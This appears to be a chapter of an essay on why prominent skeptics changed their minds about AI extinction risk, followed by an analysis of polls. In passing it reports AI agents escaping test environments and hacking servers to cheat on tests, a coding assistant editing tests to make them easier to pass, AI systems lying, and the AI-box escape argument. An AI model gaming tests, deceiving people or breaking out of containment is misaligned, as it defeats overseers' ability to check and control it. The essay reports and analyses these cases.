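In 2025, Aaronson read a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post of the same name, he regretted that he had needed "empirical reality" as well as good writing before he took the risk seriously. By then, AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and tampered with the tests that scored them, as Yudkowsky had warned they would. Aaronson still didn't know whether intelligence and goals would be independent in practice. When he reached the passage where an AI releases tiny self-copying machines that consume the surface of the Earth within days,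 he also felt that there must be practical bottlenecks, an objection Kelly had made in 2017. He nevertheless wanted governments to be much more cautious.

Aaronson also stood by one of his objections from 2008, when he had asked what good it would do to think about AI so early. He told a reader in 2025 that he still thought the question was a fair one, and that Yudkowsky may even have hastened the danger, because the attention Yudkowsky drew to AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. But Aaronson thought that by 2025 people could do some good by asking for specific things, such as transparency rules and more safety research.

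The biggest concession came in September 2026, just after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he and his readers had been wrong about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that Yudkowsky had been right. He recalled that skeptics used to promise they would worry once AI agents escaped containment and hacked websites together, and once AI solved famous mathematical problems. Both had now happened, the first in July, when agents broke out of their test environments and hacked into servers to steal data. He granted that talk of AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion, but said that believers could now point to front-page news instead of relying on arguments.

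The front page supports less than that. A proof about fluids shows that machines can do some of the hardest intellectual work, which bears on the first premise of the early case, but it doesn't show what a more capable machine would try to do. The break-ins are more relevant because they are evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents were trying to cheat on tests, and Omohundro's chess robot broke into other computers for the same kind of reason, because it would help with an ordinary task. Aaronson took some comfort that the agents weren't pursuing strange goals of their own, but Omohundro's robot wasn't either. The break-ins are weaker evidence that people couldn't stop such a system, since nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed when Aaronson wrote his August post.

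Aaronson didn't attach a new probability to extinction. In August he had written that he doubted this was literally humanity's last year.

### Hofstadter and the fear of being eclipsed

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from lifeless matter. The book drew many people into AI research, but Hofstadter doubted for decades that the field would get very far in his lifetime.

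He explained why in a 2023 podcast interview with Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He thought it would take centuries to make such rigid systems behave fluidly, and he imagined that machines would approach the human level without passing it. He saw no reason in principle why machines couldn't rival people, but like Aaronson, he was calm because he thought this was far off.

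Machines then began doing things he had thought computers couldn't do. His examples were the chess computer Deep Blue, the programs that beat the best Go players, machine translation, and finally systems that answered hard questions in ordinary language and wrote poetry. The design of the newest systems also surprised him, because he believed that signals in their networks travelled in only one direction and had never expected depth to come from that. His books had put self-reference, a kind of loop, at the centre of the human self. He said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought about it every day. When asked how soon machines would overtake people, he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

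He did not credit Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's arguments, and his fear differed somewhat from theirs. He thought it was conceivable, but not clear, that machines would destroy humanity. He was depressed by the prospect of people becoming insignificant beside something they could understand no better than cockroaches understand people. Someone could share that fear and still reject the claim that most goals lead a machine to seek power.

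The date of his change is also uncertain. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the online post that brought the interview to wide attention, noted that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. He had once told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified. But in public he had criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, and people who doubted those systems cited him as an authority. People who read the interview in 2023 could easily conclude that ChatGPT had changed his mind in a few months, when he had been worried for about a decade.

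Hofstadter still did not trust the machines. In the same month as the online discussion, The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reported his warning that it would be a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience beyond text as reliable authorities about the world.

### Tyson and the AI in a box

Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, credited an argument with changing his mind. He described it at the end of a public panel in February 2018, according to the transcript of the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018). He had said publicly that he didn't fear AI because he could unplug it or shoot it if it got out of hand. Then he heard a podcast in which the writer Sam Harris put this remark to a guest, who answered that an AI locked in a box, cut off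 from the outside world, "gets out of the box every time."

Tyson worked out for himself that a machine that understood his feelings and wants better than he did could find an argument that would convince him to open the box. He compared the box's keeper to a group of chimpanzees who suspect that a room is dangerous and agree to stay out of it. A person throws in a banana, which none of them had thought of, and they abandon the plan. Tyson told the audience, "Yes, we're all going to die," and then took it back for a laugh.

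Tyson had forgotten the guest's name, but it was probably Yudkowsky, whose conversation with Harris had come out a week earlier. "Every time" was an exaggeration. Yudkowsky had tested the idea in five games, playing the AI while another person played the keeper, and by his own account he got out in three. That is still impressive for a human player, and a keeper who fails even occasionally is a poor safeguard. The argument is a good reply to "just unplug it", but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a machine or that it will have bad goals.

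InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* describes a conference talk, apparently from mid-2023, in which Tyson dismissed the idea of AI overlords ruling the world. He complained that when industry leaders say people should fear AI, everyone assumes they know what they are talking about. He accepted that the technology needed some checks, but he didn't become a campaigner.

In March 2026 he went much further. Closing a panel that included Soares, he said "I have to agree with Nate" and called for a treaty under which nobody would build superintelligence. In the transcript of the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), he explains this by pointing to the Cold War, much of which he had lived through. He thought the two sides had negotiated because they realised a nuclear exchange would kill everyone. This supports the idea that a treaty is possible rather than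 the idea that AI is dangerous. Ordinary progress in AI didn't frighten him. He said that people had got used to chess computers, Siri and satellite navigation.

To support his theoretical argument, Soares told the panel that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, sometimes edits the tests its work has to pass to make them easier. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, heard the case that evening and rejected it. He answered that such systems predict the next word and don't set their own objectives, and he expected other AIs to keep a superintelligence under control. But he said people would have to decide what to allow once systems began to improve themselves.

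News coverage made Tyson's position look new. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* described him as someone who doesn't usually call for global bans, and didn't mention 2018. Someone who read only that story might credit Soares's book or recent advances in AI, while someone who knew only the 2018 transcript would credit the podcast. Given the 2023 talk in between, it is hard to say how long the argument about the box continued to persuade him, or whether it had anything to do with the treaty.

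### A journalist who trusted institutions

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of the effective altruism movement, expecting to hear about malaria nets and caged hens, but most people he met wanted to talk about AI. He warned in Vox that the movement was turning away from the world's poorest people to speculate about a technology that didn't exist.

Eleven years later, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was extremely obvious he had been wrong. He recalled reasoning that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it and insurers would be preparing for it. He had also thought of himself as a grumpy empiricist and distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination.

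The first of these was a sensible rule for an outsider who couldn't judge the technical arguments, but the institutions weren't looking for the danger. Most computer scientists hadn't foreseen how far deep learning would go, and Covid showed Matthews that businesses were badly prepared for sudden change. Computer scientists didn't issue a joint statement until May 2023, so a reader who followed his rule would have started to worry eight years after Matthews dismissed the subject.

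Matthews now gives more weight to forecasts from the people he met, because of their record. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when actual investment was heading for $650 to $700 billion. Judging people by their record is better than trusting their manner or reputation. But these people earned their record by correctly judging how fast AI would grow, and the forecasting tournament found almost no link between accuracy on such questions and estimates of long-term risk. Matthews said his error was to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not a failure to adopt anyone's exact view of the danger. He remained very skeptical of predictions that the economy would grow by 30% a year.

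Matthews has also changed employers and now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which supports work on AI safety. His reasons for changing his mind may be good, but a journalist who still held his 2015 view would probably not have taken the job.

*The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) takes one subject at a time, including economics, alignment and control, and sets out the old belief and the reasons for it before explaining what changed. On economics, for example, Borretti had found it reassuring that automation eliminated 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 without causing mass unemployment. Treating each subject separately makes the change of mind easier to examine and shows that someone may become worried about work and about losing control of machines for unrelated reasons.

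### People who stayed put or moved the other way

The same events did not change other skeptics' minds. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason magazine, Chilson (2026) responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book by demanding extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim and complaining that they offered a chain of thought experiments instead. He wrote this before the July break-ins. Commenting on Aaronson's 2025 post, a reader named Paul Topping repeated the objection that talk of AI takeover distracts from present problems. He added that people who imagine a disaster decades away wrongly assume that nobody will have invented better tools for controlling AI by then.

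Two of the early skeptics restated their positions soon after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023, Hanson argued in Quillette that a sudden takeover by one self-improving system was still unlikely, and Lanier argued in The New Yorker that people should think of AI as a tool, not a creature. Both had made these arguments long before, and neither argument assumed that chatbots were impossible, so the arrival of chatbots didn't refute them.

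One former believer went in the opposite direction because of an argument. *Superintelligence* had convinced this person, who regarded AI as humanity's greatest threat for about ten years. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* explains that the physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity then persuaded them that the standard case rests on a mistaken philosophy. Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so no machine could be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees. Aaronson had suspected something similar in 2008, and a machine's speed is a problem for both versions of the argument. Still, this well-read person became less worried despite a decade of rapid progress in AI.

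### A newcomer who couldn't decide

An account from early 2022, before ChatGPT, shows how far the arguments alone could persuade someone. A Finnish data scientist with a master's degree and several years' experience in machine learning had joined a local effective altruism group. Her friends there thought AI might destroy humanity, while her professors and colleagues didn't. She decided to read until she either agreed with her friends or could say exactly where they went wrong.

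She had avoided the question for years. At first she told herself that she didn't know enough, and later that she wasn't talented enough to help. She tried worrying about engineered diseases instead, until she noticed that she found dangers plausible mainly when she knew nothing about the field involved.

In 2021 she finished Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and took AI risk less seriously afterward. Among other things, a passage about copying the values of AIs built by aliens in other universes made it hard for her to trust the more sensible chapters. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* seemed much more credible to her because it started from existing technology. She then took an online course on AI safety and asked three participants with backgrounds in machine learning what had convinced them. All three named *Superintelligence*. Her friends at home most often answered that they had started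 reading about the subject because they had always thought it important.

That answer is a problem for anyone who judges an argument by how many people it converts. If the people who finish the book already found its conclusion plausible, many of them will believe it even if the book persuaded nobody.

Tyson's argument had no effect on her. In 2016 she had played a role-playing game in which her character, a dying teenage hacker, released a superintelligent AI because it promised to remember her forever. The organisers later explained that the game was based on a real thought experiment about whether people could keep such an AI in a box. She thought the experiment was rather useless because she couldn't see why anyone would expect the box to hold. The argument changed Tyson's mind because he had been relying on the off switch. Hearing that the switch would fail gave her no new reason to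 worry, since she had never relied on it.

By the end she could explain why many popular reassurances were wrong, and she agreed that making a powerful AI safe would be very hard. But she was fairly sure that deep learning alone wouldn't produce human-level AI, and she still had no overall opinion. She also saw that she had reasons to fear either conclusion. If the danger was real, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it wasn't, the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. In discussions she had begun to play a version of herself that fitted in with AI safety enthusiasts, and she found that this kept her from noticing what she actually thought.

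### What people's stated reasons can show

Aaronson, Hofstadter and Matthews mostly attribute their changes of mind to what AI systems did. Tyson, in his 2018 account, and the reader of Deutsch attribute theirs to arguments, which made Tyson more concerned and the reader less so. Trust in particular people also played a supporting part. Matthews relies on a group's forecasting record, and Hofstadter recalls hearing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, say that part of him regretted his life's work. None of them says that a single incident was enough. Aaronson had changed his mind about the importance of AI years before the break-ins.

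Personal accounts are weak evidence that events persuade informed people and arguments don't, because people who change their minds are much more likely to write about it than people who don't. Suppose that 1,000 informed skeptics live through the same few years and 100 of them become worried. If one in five of those 100 publishes an essay about changing their mind, and one in a hundred of the other 900 publishes one about staying the same, there will be 20 essays by converts and 9 by people who are still skeptical. Someone who read all 29 would think that most of the skeptics had changed their minds, although only a tenth of them had.

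A second difficulty is that people may misremember their old opinions. Aaronson's list of what skeptics once said they were waiting for closely resembles the news of summer 2026, even including agents conspiring to hack websites. He may be remembering accurately, but in 2008 he wrote that he would guess many centuries or millennia, and people who recall an old opinion after an event tend to recall the parts that the event has made relevant. It also sounds better to say that the evidence changed than that one's friends or employer did, and people may not know how much their friends or employer influenced them.

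Even an honest and accurate account of a change of mind can't fully separate the influence of arguments from that of events. When Aaronson saw AI systems tampering with their own tests, he recognised the behaviour as something Yudkowsky had warned about. A person who had never heard the warning might have seen a software bug. The early arguments may have failed to persuade him in 2008 but still determined what he learned from the news in 2025. Similarly, Soares could use events to support an argument he once had to make with thought experiments alone.

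To separate the two, researchers would need skeptics who wrote down their estimates and reasons in advance. They could then record what each person learned about new incidents, and compare people who already knew the early case with people who didn't. The forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 left such records, and surveying them again would provide better evidence than more essays by converts.

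### Polls of the public and of AI researchers

Pollsters choose whom to ask, so their results don't depend on who decides to write an essay. But to show a trend, they have to ask the same question in the same words each time. Agreement differed by 11 percentage points between two 2023 polls, one on the CAIS statement and one on a very similar sentence. If the second poll had come three years later, readers could have mistaken the gap for a large change in public opinion.

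The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both:

| Poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
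| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. Each poll included thousands of people, so a rise of 14 points is far too large to be chance. But those eight months included the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the CAIS statement. Two measurements can't show which of these mattered. Weekly polls might have shown whether concern jumped in the days after the statement or had already risen by then.

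After 2023 the figures hardly moved, and the drop from 52% to 50% is small enough to be sampling error. General concern did not fall back to its earlier level, though people may have talked about extinction less. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) suggests that people lost interest in extinction as they began to use AI for work, school and children's parties.

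Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, so its measure of concern may include people who worry only about jobs or cheating at school. Other wording can produce a different trend. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, while Pew's measure of concern stayed flat. These results are compatible, because someone who finds AI useful at work may decide that its benefits match its harms and still be more concerned than excited about where it is going.

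AI Impacts has asked about extinction more directly, though it surveyed AI researchers, not the public. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 it asked them how likely it was that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad (e.g., human extinction). The median answer was 5% each time. The 2022 survey finished before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 survey followed the CAIS statement, so neither ChatGPT nor the statement seems to have changed the typical researcher's estimate much. But people like round numbers, and if a large group in the middle of the range answers exactly 5%, many others can raise or lower their estimates without changing the median.

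All of these results predate Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, and the break-ins of July 2026, so they can't show the effect of either. The voter poll from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought extinction likely, would be a useful baseline for measuring the effect of the break-ins. If the pollsters repeated it that October and found 33%, opinion would almost certainly have changed, because sampling error alone rarely produces a gap of more than about two points between two polls of 3,000 people. But voters would also have heard about the Navier–Stokes solution in September, and the poll couldn't show how much of the six-point rise was due to each event.

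Asking people whether they had heard of the break-ins would help less than it seems to, because those who had would mostly be people who follow AI news, and they may have been more worried to begin with. Researchers learn more when an incident happens to occur during a survey. People interviewed in the days before and after it should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their answers probably comes from the incident. This would measure only the immediate reaction, which might fade within weeks.

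Belief in a risk should be tracked separately from how people rank it among other problems. The share of voters who put AI among their two most important issues could double because of worries about jobs or electricity bills, without any more people believing that AI could cause extinction. The share could also fall while that belief became more common, because a voter who loses her job or her health insurance may replace AI on her list of two without having changed her mind about it.
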